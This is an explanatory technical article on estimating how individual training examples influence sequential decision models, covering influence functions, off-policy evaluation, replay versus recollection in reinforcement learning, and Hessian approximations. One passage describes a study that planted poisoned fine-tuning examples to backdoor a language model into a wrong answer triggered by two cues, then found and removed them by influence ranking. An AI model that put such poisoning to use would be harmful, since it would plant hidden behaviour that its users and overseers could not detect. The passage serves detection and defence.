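# Estimating the influence of training data on the outcomes of sequential decision models

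## Training-data influence and decisions made in sequence

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something a trained model does, based on how the model would behave if that example had been missing, weighted differently or altered. Researchers use these estimates to find faulty records, explain particular outputs and choose which data to keep. They developed most of the methods for models that make one prediction at a time. Treatment policies, robots, driving agents and language models trained by reinforcement learning make decisions in sequence. Each action affects what comes next, so a single example can matter in ways that one-step methods miss.

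A case from intensive care illustrates how large such effects can be. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) used the records of 346 hospital stays, containing 6,863 steps, to estimate how well a policy for treating dangerously low blood pressure would work. Removing just one step, which had a sudden low reading in a patient who otherwise looked stable, would change the estimate by 29% of its value. An intensive-care physician who looked at the chart thought the reading was probably either a measurement error or a brief dip of no clinical importance.

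The change that comes from deleting one example and training again is that example's *leave-one-out effect*. Write $\hat\theta$ for the parameters learned from all $n$ examples, $\hat\theta_{-i}$ for the parameters learned without example $i$, and $f$ for whatever quantity the analyst cares about. The effect is then

$$f(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta).$$

In the hospital study, $f$ is the estimated value of the treatment policy. In *CUPID* (2025), a study of how to select training data for robots, it is a measure of the policy's performance. It could also be the error on one test image or the probability that a driving agent brakes in a given situation. If $f$ measures success, a negative result means that the example helped, but many researchers call the influence of a helpful example positive. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a survey of the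 field, uses this positive convention.

Measuring every leave-one-out effect directly takes one extra training run per example. For the hospital data that would mean 6,863 refits, and Gottesman and colleagues consider the approach infeasible for all but tiny problems. *Under the Influence* (2026) also rules it out for large language models. Even one run per example may be too few, because, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out, the random seed of a training run can change an example's influence considerably. To separate the example's effect from the seed's, an analyst has to train the model several times with the example and several times without it. These difficulties explain the interest in *influence functions*, which estimate the effect from derivatives of the training loss, without retraining.

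### A patient, two actions and a log

A decision problem with many steps is usually modeled as a *Markov decision process*. Suppose a nurse checks a patient's blood pressure every hour. The *state* is the patient's blood pressure, either low or normal, and the *action* is to give fluids or to wait. Every hour that begins with low pressure brings a *reward* of −1, and the episode ends once the pressure is normal. The probability that low pressure is still low at the next check is 1/4 after fluids and 3/4 after waiting. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the patient got there.

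A *transition* is one recorded step, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of transitions from the start of an episode to its end. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A very simple example is "always give fluids when blood pressure is low".

The *return* of a trajectory is its total reward, often with a *discount*: a factor below 1 that multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With a discount of 0.8, a patient whose pressure is low at the first two checks and normal at the third has a return of −1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −1.8. The *value function* gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. Under the always-fluids policy, the value $V$ of low pressure has to satisfy

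$$V = -1 + 0.8 \times 0.25 \times V,$$

which is this hour's penalty plus the discounted value of still having low pressure an hour later, weighted by the chance of that happening. The solution is −1.25. Waiting for one hour and then going back to fluids is worth −1 + 0.8 × 0.75 × (−1.25) = −1.75. The difference between the two numbers, −0.5, is the *advantage* of waiting: how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state, or in this case how much worse.

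Nobody in a real hospital knows the true chances. Suppose an analyst has only a log of three patients, all of whom got fluids. Two recovered by the next check and the third needed an extra hour. One of the four transitions in the log ended in low pressure, so the analyst estimates the chance of that outcome at one in four and the value at −1.25. Removing that transition raises the estimated value to −1, while removing any one of the other three lowers it to about −1.36. The transition that ended in low pressure therefore has more than twice the influence of any other.

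In this small example, the log comes from the same policy the analyst wants to judge. The doctors in the intensive-care records did not follow the policy under study, so judging it from those records requires *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating the value of one policy from data gathered under another.

### Where the training data come from

Sequential decision models learn from data in several ways, and what the deletion of an example means depends on which one is in use.

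In *behaviour cloning*, the learner is trained by ordinary supervised learning on recorded demonstrations to choose the action the demonstrator chose. It needs no rewards. Many robot policies are trained this way, with a person steering the arm through the task a few dozen or a few hundred times.

*Offline reinforcement learning* also starts from a fixed log, but the log includes rewards, and the aim is to learn a policy that earns as much reward as possible rather than one that copies whoever produced the data. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a doctoral thesis, reserves "offline" for learning without further data collection, because some people use the older name "batch reinforcement learning" for procedures that still gather new data between batches.

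An agent with a *replay buffer* stores each transition it experiences and samples from the buffer for its updates. The policy changes throughout training, so the buffer fills with data from many policies, as *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. The agent may use a given transition in many updates, some long after recording it, or by chance in none.

Other agents learn only from *rollouts*, trajectories that the current policy has just produced. The best-known algorithm for this is proximal policy optimization (PPO). *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes PPO training as a series of rounds. In each round, the agent runs its current policy for several episodes and fills a buffer with records. Each record holds a state, an action, a reward, the action's log-probability, an estimated value and an estimated advantage. The algorithm then updates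 the policy on small batches of these records, limiting how far the new policy may move from the old one, and the agent uses the new policy to fill the next buffer. Reinforcement learning for language models often has the same structure, with the prompt as the starting state and the model's answer as the rollout.

Deleting a demonstration or a row of an offline log leaves every other example unchanged. But an agent that gathers its own experience might have acted differently without the deleted example, and so recorded different data afterward. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, observes that the standard attribution methods all assume that later data stay the same.

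### How the effect of one example spreads

An example's effect can spread through value estimates. An algorithm computes the estimate for one state partly from its estimates for the states that follow, so a change in one state's estimate has what Gottesman and colleagues call a "ripple effect" on every state that can lead to it. The effect can also spread through the states that the policy visits. A robot that grips a cup slightly differently at the first step faces a different situation at the second, and may have learned to act quite differently there. Finally, the effect can spread through the data that the agent gathers later. According to Hu and colleagues, scores that ignore this may have errors that compound exponentially over the rounds of training.

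### Saliency and credit assignment

Two other kinds of analysis are easy to confuse with training-data attribution. Suppose a trained system recommends fluids for a patient and a doctor wants to know why.

*Saliency* methods, also known as feature attribution, look for an explanation in the patient's chart. They hold the trained model fixed and work out which parts of its present input drive the output, such as blood pressure or urine output. Training-data attribution holds the chart fixed and varies the data used to train the model. Koh and Liang (2017) drew this contrast in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, which brought influence functions into modern machine learning. Existing explanations took the model as given, and they wanted to explain where the model came from. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*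 (2025) argues that both approaches, along with a third that examines neurons and layers inside the model, rely on the same perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. They still lead to different repairs. A saliency map in which blood pressure dominates could come from a sound model or from one that learned from corrupted blood-pressure readings, and it doesn't show which past record to check.

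*Credit assignment* concerns how much each step within one episode contributed to the outcome, for example which of six hourly treatment decisions led to a patient's recovery. Advantage estimates are a common way to measure this. A decision can deserve much of the credit for a recovery yet have almost no influence as a training example, when the log contains hundreds of similar cases and the model would be much the same without this one. Credit assignment affects training-data influence in algorithms like PPO, where the advantage estimate is part of the training record. If the estimate gives credit to an action that deserved blame, the update makes that action more likely, and an attribution method may then flag the record as harmful.

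### From robust statistics to policies

Concern about single bad data points long predates deep learning. In *Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1973) thought that 5–10% wrong values in a data set were the rule rather than the exception, and cited a spot check of a clinic's medical data that had found 8–12% gross errors. He also worried that computers were processing more and more data that no competent statistician had looked at. In his 1968 doctoral thesis, he had introduced the *influence curve*, now called the influence function. To compute it, one mixes a tiny fraction of data at a chosen point into the distribution and divides the change in the estimate by that fraction, as the fraction shrinks to zero. The result is roughly the effect of one additional observation.

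Hampel's survey includes a data set of ten differences in how much two drugs prolonged sleep. Removing the largest value, 4.6, lowers the mean from 1.58 to 1.24 but leaves the median at 1.3. It therefore makes little sense to call a data point influential without saying which statistic it affects.

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured the influence of each data point by how far the fitted coefficients move when that point is deleted. He showed that the effect of each deletion can be calculated from a single fit to the full data, without running a separate regression for every point. One of his examples used American economic figures for 1947 to 1962. Deleting 1951, which Cook noted was the first full year of the Korean War, moved the coefficients the most, but 1956 had the largest residual after scaling by its standard error, so looking for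 the worst-fitting points would have missed 1951. Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, treated groups of cases as well as single ones. Koh and Liang cite their 1982 book, *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, for the formula they adapted.

In 2017, Koh and Liang mainly added a way to make the calculation feasible for models with very many parameters, and evidence that the estimates remain useful for neural networks, which violate the assumptions behind the formula. In 2020, Gottesman and colleagues applied the idea to sequential decisions, a field where "influence" already had a different meaning. Munos and Moore had used the word in 2002 for the change in a value function when the reward at one state changes. Gottesman and colleagues, like Cook, used it for the effect of deleting data, which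 they could compute exactly for the estimators they studied.

Earlier researchers studied how training data influenced estimates of a fixed policy's value. Later researchers studied its influence on the agents themselves. According to *D'BEAST* (2026), a study of driving agents, Deshmukh and colleagues retrained an offline agent without whole clusters of trajectories to see which clusters influenced a decision, and Hiraoka and colleagues estimated the influence of individual experiences and removed the harmful ones to improve the agent. Hu and colleagues were the first to study influence on agents trained with PPO, though only within one round of data at a time. *RL-IF* (2026) tracks influence across rounds, where changing one record can alter both the later parameters and the rollouts that the agent later produces.

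## Stating the question: which data, which outcome, which alternative history

Two analysts can correctly calculate the influence of the same record and still get different answers, because "what if this record had been missing?" can mean several things. Rege studies adaptive learning, in which the learner helps generate its own training data, and argues that an analyst must specify three things before choosing an estimator: the unit to change, what happens to later data, and the quantity to measure.

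The unit of data could be a transition, a whole trajectory, or a prompt together with all the answers a language model gave to it. It could also be a single *occurrence*, meaning one use of a record in one update. An agent with a replay buffer may use the same transition fifty times, and skipping one of those uses is a much smaller change than erasing the transition. Rege works with occurrences because what a learner learns from a record depends on when the learner uses it.

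The choice about later data matters only for an agent that gathers its own experience. The analyst can either keep the later data as they were or let the altered agent gather new data. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 workshop paper, keeps the later data fixed, while *RL-IF* lets them change. Hu and colleagues avoid the choice by measuring the effect on a version of the agent saved soon after the update. The table gives a question for each common combination.

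| Unit changed | Later data | Quantity measured | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour in a hospital log | Independent of the learner | Estimated value of a treatment policy | How would the estimate change without this blood-pressure reading? |
| One demonstration | Independent of the learner | A robot's success rate | How often would the robot succeed if it had never seen this demonstration? |
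| One transition in a replay buffer | Kept as recorded | Return of the final agent | What return would the agent earn if it had never learned from this transition but the rest of its buffer were the same? |
| One record from the latest rollouts | Not needed yet | Probability of an action soon after the update | Did this record make the agent more likely to brake here? |
| One use of a record | Kept as recorded | Return of the final policy | What if the agent had skipped this record in round 3, then trained on the same later rollouts? |
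| One use of a record | Gathered anew | Return of the final policy | What if it had skipped this record in round 3, then produced its own later rollouts? |
| One prompt and its answers | Gathered anew | Average reward of the final language model | How good would the model be if it had never practised on this prompt? |

### Removing, reweighting or altering an example

The analyst also has to choose what to do to the unit. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, include this choice in their own scheme, which defines influence by the behaviour measured, the intervention on the example, and the training process that turns the intervention into a different model. If $\theta'$ stands for the parameters that result, the influence is

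$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta') - f(\hat\theta)\big],$$

where the expectation averages over any randomness in training or evaluation. The training process could be a complete retraining, a single gradient step from the present parameters, or a search for the nearest new optimum. Li and colleagues argue that researchers often blame approximation error when two methods rank examples differently, although the methods may be estimating different quantities.

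To separate these explanations, they needed a model for which they could compute the right answers. They chose logistic regression because its regularized training loss has a single optimum, and trained it on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They then varied one choice at a time and compared the rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Removing an example produced nearly the same ranking as giving it slightly more weight, with a τ of 0.98, but τ fell to 0.77 at the largest extra weight they tried. Measuring the model's raw score for the correct class instead of its loss gave a τ of 0.41. The training process mattered most, since the ranking based on one gradient step was almost unrelated to the ranking based on re-optimization, with a τ of 0.04.

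For a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, τ was near zero even between removing an example and giving it extra weight. This is weaker evidence that the two interventions differ, because further optimization may have moved the network more than either intervention did. That could explain why the two gave influences of different sign for roughly nine in ten examples or more.

The measured quantity also affects how useful the scores are. Li and colleagues mislabelled a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and looked for them with TracIn, a method that sums products of gradients over saved versions of the model. When they measured the loss on trusted images, 54% of the images ranked in the most harmful tenth were mislabelled. The figure rose to 83% when they measured the score of the correct class instead. The same switch lowered the figure for an inverse-Hessian method from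 65% to 49%, so the best quantity to measure depends on the method.

In another test, they fine-tuned a language model on science questions and planted examples that taught it to give a wrong answer when two cues appeared together. They used TracIn to rank the examples by their influence on the score of the answer itself, then removed the top 10%. The model then gave the planted wrong answer about 5% of the time, down from 81%.

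Altering a training example is different from removing it. *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) treats correcting a label as removing the old example and adding one with the new label. To a first approximation, the effect of the correction is the sum of these two effects. Altering an example can therefore have a large effect even if removing it would have little.

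Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found this pattern in four language models. They used influence functions to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to most affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the answers in these examples with refusals reliably made the models decline more often. It also worked better than rewriting randomly chosen examples, which matters because adding refusals anywhere should teach a model to refuse.

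In reinforcement learning, the natural choice is to alter a reward. Doing so can also change the advantage estimates for earlier steps of the same episode, so the analyst has to decide whether to recompute them. When Rege removes an occurrence, the learner doesn't learn from it, but the event still happened. If a nurse gave fluids, for example, the patient's later readings still reflect that treatment. Erasing the event itself would mean inventing what the nurse did instead.

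### Keeping the later data or gathering them again

In *fixed-log replay*, the analyst repeats training with one example changed but gives the learner the same later data that the original learner recorded. In *recollection*, the analyst makes the same change but lets the altered learner collect its own data from that point on. In both cases, everything before the change stays the same.

This choice predates work on attribution. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) asked how a system would have performed if a different model had been running when the data were collected. In image recognition, an analyst can replay the old images because a classifier's answers don't affect which images arrive next. In advertising, users and advertisers may react to a new model. An analyst can still ask how the new model would have performed "without incurring user or advertiser reactions",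 as long as the question states that assumption. Fixed-log replay makes a similar assumption about everything the learner influences.

Replay can also diverge from the original run even when no data is removed. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) replayed the batches from a language model's training in their original order, with the same starting model, rewards and settings, but the replayed model drifted away from the original learning curve. The usual update subtracts a baseline from the reward. On average this doesn't change the update while a model learns from its own rollouts, but once small numerical differences separate the replayed model from the one that generated the rollouts, the baseline term pushes them further apart. To avoid counting this drift as part of a record's influence, an analyst should compare the replay without the record to a replay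 that keeps it, not to the original run.

### A bandit with two rounds

A two-armed *bandit* is a learner that repeatedly chooses between two options with random rewards. Rege uses one to prove that replay and recollection can give different answers about whether a record helped or hurt.

Call the options A and B, and let $p$ be the learner's probability of choosing A. If A pays, the learner raises its log-odds for A:

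$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{\eta}{p},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If B pays, the learner subtracts $\eta/(1-p)$ instead. If the chosen arm pays nothing, $p$ stays the same. Dividing by the probability of the choice makes up for how seldom the learner tries an unlikely arm.

In Rege's example the learner starts with a probability of 1/4 for A and a learning rate of (ln 3)/4 in the first round. It chooses A, and A pays. Its log-odds rise by ln 3, which takes $p$ to exactly 1/2. Without this record, $p$ would have stayed at 1/4. The proof has A always paying, B paying almost as often, and a learning rate above 1 in the second round. A 90% chance of payment for B and a learning rate of 1.5 are enough. The second round can then go in three ways:

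| Second round | Chance, record kept | Chance, record removed | Final $p$, record kept | Final $p$, record removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| B pays | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| B does not pay | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

With the record kept, the expected final probability of A is 0.523. Fixed-log replay removes the record but leaves the second round unchanged, so the chances in the second column still apply, and the expected probability rises to 0.528. Since A is the better arm, the record seems to have done slight harm. Under recollection, the learner enters the second round with $p$ at 1/4 and chooses A half as often. The expected probability falls to 0.296, so the record helped a great deal.

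The reversal comes from the division by $p$. A learner that chooses A with probability 1/4 updates more after a reward from A than one that chooses it with probability 1/2. In replay, the altered learner gets this larger update as often as the original learner chose A, although it would have chosen A much less often if it had selected its own actions.

Rege's main text gives another explanation, in which the learner tries a worse arm, gets no reward, and so moves toward the better one. That cannot happen under the paper's update rule, which multiplies each update by the reward. A choice that earns no reward therefore doesn't change the learner, and its influence is zero under both replay and recollection. The proof in the appendix is sound, but it concerns a case where the learner chose the better arm and was rewarded.

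### The part that replay leaves out

Rege's general result splits the recollection influence into two parts. Suppose the analyst multiplies the example's weight in its update by $1+\varepsilon$, so that $\varepsilon = -1$ removes it. Influence is then the rate at which the expected outcome changes with $\varepsilon$, starting from $\varepsilon = 0$. A positive value means that a little more weight raises the outcome. Write $h$ for the history up to and including the example, $c$ for a possible continuation, and $Q_\varepsilon(c)$ for the probability of that continuation. Then

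$$I_{\text{recollection}} = \mathbb{E}\big[I_{\text{replay}} \mid h\big] + \sum_c \frac{dQ_\varepsilon(c)}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} f\big(\theta(h,c)\big).$$

The expectation averages the replay influence over the continuations that the original learner might have encountered. The sum accounts for the shift in future data. It multiplies the final outcome of each continuation by how much more or less likely that continuation becomes. The sum is zero if the learner has no effect on its later data or if every continuation leads to the same outcome.

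In the bandit, the expected replay influence is about −0.010 and the future-data term about +0.236, which gives a recollection influence of +0.226. Almost all of the record's influence therefore comes from changing which arm the learner tries next. Small reweightings can also mislead about the effect of removing a record. When B gives a reward in the second round, giving the first record slightly less weight raises the final probability of A, but removing the record lowers it.

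### What logs can reveal

Improving the replay can't supply the missing term, the recollection effect. Rege imagines an analyst who knows the probability of every continuation under the original learner and the exact result of replaying each one with the example at any weight. Even this analyst may be unable to work out that effect.

The proof uses a learner whose state after the first round is 0 if it learned from the record and −1 if it did not. In the second round the environment returns 1 or 0, which is the final outcome. The chance of a 1 is $\sigma(\gamma\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the learner's state, $\gamma$ is a fixed property of the environment and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which equals one half at zero. With the record kept, the chance is 50% whatever $\gamma$ is, so the original logs look the same in all these environments. Under replay, the effect of removing the record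 is always zero, because the recorded result alone determines the outcome. Under recollection, removing the record lowers the chance of a 1 to 12% if $\gamma$ is 2 and raises it to 88% if $\gamma$ is −2.

This example is difficult because the environment responds to the learner's internal state in an unknown way. Rege shows that logs are enough when the learner affects the future only through its actions, whose probabilities are known. An ordinary Markov decision process meets this condition, because the policy influences the next state and the reward only through the action it chooses. A training program that inspects the learner's parameters to pick harder tasks would violate it, unless the analyst knew the program's rule.

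When the condition holds, the analyst can reweight each continuation by the ratio of its probabilities under the altered and the original learner. The environment's own probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{Q_\varepsilon(c)}{Q_0(c)} = \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi^{\varepsilon}_s(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_s(a_s \mid x_s)}.$$

Here $t$ is the round of the altered record, $T$ is the last round, $x_s$ is the state in round $s$, $a_s$ is the action taken, and $\pi_s$ and $\pi^{\varepsilon}_s$ are the original and the altered policy. In the bandit, removing the record halves the weight of the continuation in which the learner chose A and multiplies the weight of each of the other two by 1.5. Applying these weights to the final probabilities from replay gives 0.296, the same answer as recollection, without requiring any new choices by the learner.

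The method also requires *overlap*, meaning that the original learner must have had some chance of producing every continuation that the altered learner could produce. If the original learner never tried an action in some state, its logs contain no evidence of what would follow. The analyst must also know the learner's update rule and be able to calculate the measured quantity from the distribution of the logs.

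Even then, Rege's result concerns what one could learn from the full distribution of logs, whereas a real training run supplies only one continuation after each record. The weight on that continuation is a product with one factor for every later action, so over thousands of actions it can become extremely large or close to zero. An effect that is recoverable in principle may therefore still be very hard to estimate in practice.

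### When replay comes close

Replay is a good approximation when the learner changes slowly. Rege proves this for two-armed bandits in which each arm's probability stays between $c$ and $1-c$ and the learning rate never exceeds $c/(1-c)$. Let $L_f$ be the most that the measured quantity can change per unit of change in the final $p$. Write $\eta_t$ for the learning rate in the round of the altered record, $N$ for the number of rounds after it, and $S$ for the sum of the learning rates in those later rounds. The gap between recollection influence and expected replay influence is then at most

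$$\frac{N\,S\,\eta_t\,L_f}{16\,c^3}.$$

Halving every learning rate cuts this bound to a quarter, which is why Rege describes the gap as on the order of the squared learning rate. The example with opposite signs does not meet these conditions, because its second learning rate is above 1 and $c/(1-c)$ is always below 1.

However, the bound can be very loose. With a constant learning rate, it grows with the square of the number of remaining rounds. For 100 later rounds, a learning rate of 0.01 and probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, it allows a gap of 62.5 in the influence on a probability. The true gap may be tiny, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. The proof also doesn't cover neural networks.

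An analyst can also compromise by recollecting for only a few rounds. In Rege's truncated version, the altered learner affects the data for the next $L$ rounds. After that, the data follow the probabilities that the original learner would have produced, while the altered learner keeps training on them. With $L = 0$ this is expected replay, and with $L = T - t$ it is full recollection. The error is exactly the sum of the future-data effects in the rounds left out, and it is at most

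$$B\sum_{s=t+L+1}^{T}\lambda_s\,\Delta_s\prod_{u=t+1}^{s-1}\rho_u.$$

In this formula, $B$ limits how far the altered example moves the learner at first, and $\rho_u$ limits the factor by which the update in round $u$ can multiply that difference. $\lambda_s$ limits how strongly the data in round $s$ depend on the learner, and $\Delta_s$ limits how much the events of that round can change the expected outcome. If every $\rho_u$ is 0.9 and the other limits stay constant, recollecting data for 20 rounds of a long run reduces the bound to about 12% of its value for replay. If updates magnify differences instead, the rounds left out may matter more than the ones included.

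Rege interprets Hu and colleagues' scores as an approximation to this truncated influence, where $L$ is small and what is measured is a nearby saved policy. Whether a short window is good enough depends on the four limits, which are hard to know for a large network. However, *RL-IF* found that including the future-data term barely changed the accuracy of its scores in two short PPO tests.

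## Computing influence with the Hessian for a single prediction

The easiest case has one model, one fixed data set and one prediction to explain. The learner does not affect its own data, so the analyst only has to work out how much the model would change if one training example had been given less weight. Methods for policies and agents reuse this calculation, usually with a different quantity in place of the prediction.

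### Deriving the influence function

Suppose training minimizes the average loss over $n$ examples,

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta),$$

and the minimum is at $\hat\theta$. Koh and Liang start by giving one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, which moves the minimum to

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \big\{ R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta) \big\}.$$

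Each example already has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so $\varepsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$. The gradient, which is the vector of first derivatives, is zero at a minimum:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

This equation holds for every small $\varepsilon$, so its derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ is zero too. At $\varepsilon = 0$ that gives

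$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad H = \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how steeply the training loss curves in each direction. Solving for the derivative gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

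To estimate the effect of removing $z$, the analyst extends this slope in a straight line to $\varepsilon = -1/n$. The chain rule then turns the change in parameters into a change in the target $f$:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The rightmost factor measures how strongly the example pulls on each parameter, which is small if the model already fits the example well. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a change in the parameters, which is small in directions where the loss on the rest of the data would rise steeply and large where it would hardly change. The leftmost factor measures how sensitive the target is to the parameters.

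The inverse Hessian takes the most computation, but leaving it out changes which training examples appear harmful. Koh and Liang showed this with a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful for a test image of a 7 and every 1 appeared harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so the dot product of two images can't be negative either. With it, many of the harmful images were 7s drawn in a way that made the test image look less typical.

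### A regression with three points

Take the model $y = \theta x$ and fit it by least squares to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). The best slope is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 2 + 3\cdot 6}{1^2 + 2^2 + 3^2} = \frac{23}{14} \approx 1.643.$$

Without the third point the remaining two lie exactly on a line of slope 1, so the leave-one-out effect on $\theta$ is −0.643.

For the influence function, let the loss of each point be half its squared error. The gradient for the third point is $(3\hat\theta - 6)\times 3 \approx -3.214$, and the Hessian is the average of $x^2$, or 14/3. The estimated effect is therefore

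$$\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{3}{14}\times(-3.214) \approx -0.230,$$

which has the right sign but only about a third of the right size. The estimates for the other points are closer:

| Point removed | New slope | Actual change | Influence estimate | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.692 | +0.049 | +0.046 | 1/14 |
| (2, 2) | 1.900 | +0.257 | +0.184 | 4/14 |
| (3, 6) | 1.000 | −0.643 | −0.230 | 9/14 |

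The error has a simple cause. Removing a point takes away its pull and also its share of the curvature. The third point contributes 9 of the 14 units in the sum of squares, so once it is gone the other points resist with a strength of only 5. The influence function still divides by 14. A point's share of the curvature is its *leverage*, and dividing the estimate by one minus the leverage repairs it:

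$$\frac{-0.230}{1 - 9/14} \approx -0.643.$$

This correction is exact in least-squares regression, so Cook could compute the effect of every deletion from a single fit. In logistic regression it amounts to a single step of Newton's method, which gives a good approximation. The leverages in a regression add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. With one parameter and a thousand similar points, the correction is negligible. It matters for small data sets, flexible models and unusual points, which are often the points an analyst is looking for.

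### What neural networks break

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the loss has second derivatives, and that the Hessian has an inverse. Ordinary regularized logistic regression meets all three conditions, but a typical neural network may meet none.

Engineers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money or avoid overfitting, so the gradient is not zero as the derivation requires. Many networks also use units whose output has a kink, where the derivative does not exist. If a network has more parameters than its data can determine, the parameters can move in some directions without changing the loss. The loss has zero curvature in those directions, so the Hessian has no inverse. Away from a minimum, the curvature can also be negative in some directions, and the formula then moves the parameters the wrong way.

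Koh and Liang examined kinks separately, using a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss has a kink. When they set the derivatives at the kink to zero, the formula greatly overestimated the effects of removal. When they instead kept the trained weights and replaced the loss with a smooth curve only for the influence calculation, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.95.

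The usual remedy for bad curvatures is *damping*, adding a positive number $\lambda$ to every curvature before inverting. Damping makes the inverse exist, but it also shrinks the estimates, most of all in flat directions. In the regression above, a damping of 1 would change the estimate from −0.230 to −0.189.

Many researchers also replace the Hessian with the *Gauss–Newton* matrix, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters and keeps only the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. For common losses this matrix never has negative curvature, so any positive damping makes it invertible.

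Damping and the Gauss–Newton approximation change what the influence formula estimates. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) explains that the modified formula describes how a trained network's parameters would respond if one example were given more weight, with penalties for moving the parameters far and for changing the network's outputs on its training data. This response is called the *proximal Bregman response function*, and it is meaningful even for a partly trained network. It is not the result of retraining from scratch, and Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss large reorganizations of a model during training.

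### Multiplying by the inverse without building it

A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries. For a model with a million parameters, which is small by current standards, that is a trillion entries. Inverting the matrix takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. Practical methods for large networks therefore do not build the full Hessian.

The first way to reduce computation is to choose the order of multiplication. An analyst usually has a few targets and very many training examples, so it is faster to compute $s = H^{-1}\nabla f$ once for each target and then take the dot product of $s$ with each example's gradient. The remaining problem is how to compute $s$.

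A *Hessian-vector product* helps here. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$, and automatic differentiation can compute it in about the time of an ordinary gradient, without ever writing down $H$. The method of *conjugate gradients* uses such products to minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}t^{\top}Ht - v^{\top}t,$$

whose lowest point is at $t = H^{-1}v$. An exact answer can take as many iterations as there are parameters, though far fewer often suffice. Every iteration goes through the whole data set.

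Koh and Liang found it faster to use a stochastic series, often called LiSSA after the optimization algorithm it comes from. It relies on the matrix version of the geometric series,

$$H^{-1} = I + (I-H) + (I-H)^2 + \dots,$$

which converges once one scales the loss so that no curvature exceeds 1. In the regression, multiplying the curvature of 14/3 by 0.1 gives 0.467, and the series becomes 1 + 0.533 + 0.533² + … Ten terms come within 0.2% of the right value. In practice the algorithm builds up the sum one term at a time, with a Hessian estimated from one random example or a small batch at each step. Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps on 55,000 images, so they got accurate estimates without even visiting every image.

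The series converges slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat. If the scaled curvature in a direction is 0.001, each step removes only a thousandth of the remaining error in that direction. Grosse and colleagues note that accurate results often take thousands of iterations, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and the analyst has to start again for every new target.

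### Small matrices in place of one large one

Grosse and colleagues avoided the iterations by approximating the Gauss–Newton matrix in a form that is easy to invert. Their method, EK-FAC, uses the fact that the gradient with respect to a layer's weights is a product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the derivatives that arrive at its outputs during backpropagation.

The approximation treats the layers as independent, which leaves one block of the matrix for each layer. Within a layer, it treats the inputs as independent of the output derivatives, so the block becomes a Kronecker product $A \otimes S$, a large matrix made of every product of an entry of $A$ and an entry of $S$. $A$ holds the average products of inputs, and $S$ holds the average products of output derivatives. The algorithm then finds the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, the directions that each matrix only stretches, and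 combines them into directions for the whole block. Finally, it measures the curvature along each combined direction again instead of using the value implied by the Kronecker product. This step is the "eigenvalue correction" in the name, and the damping is also added here.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature block has a trillion entries. $A$, $S$ and the corrected curvatures have only a million entries each. The algorithm decomposes $A$ and $S$ once and reuses the decompositions for every target.

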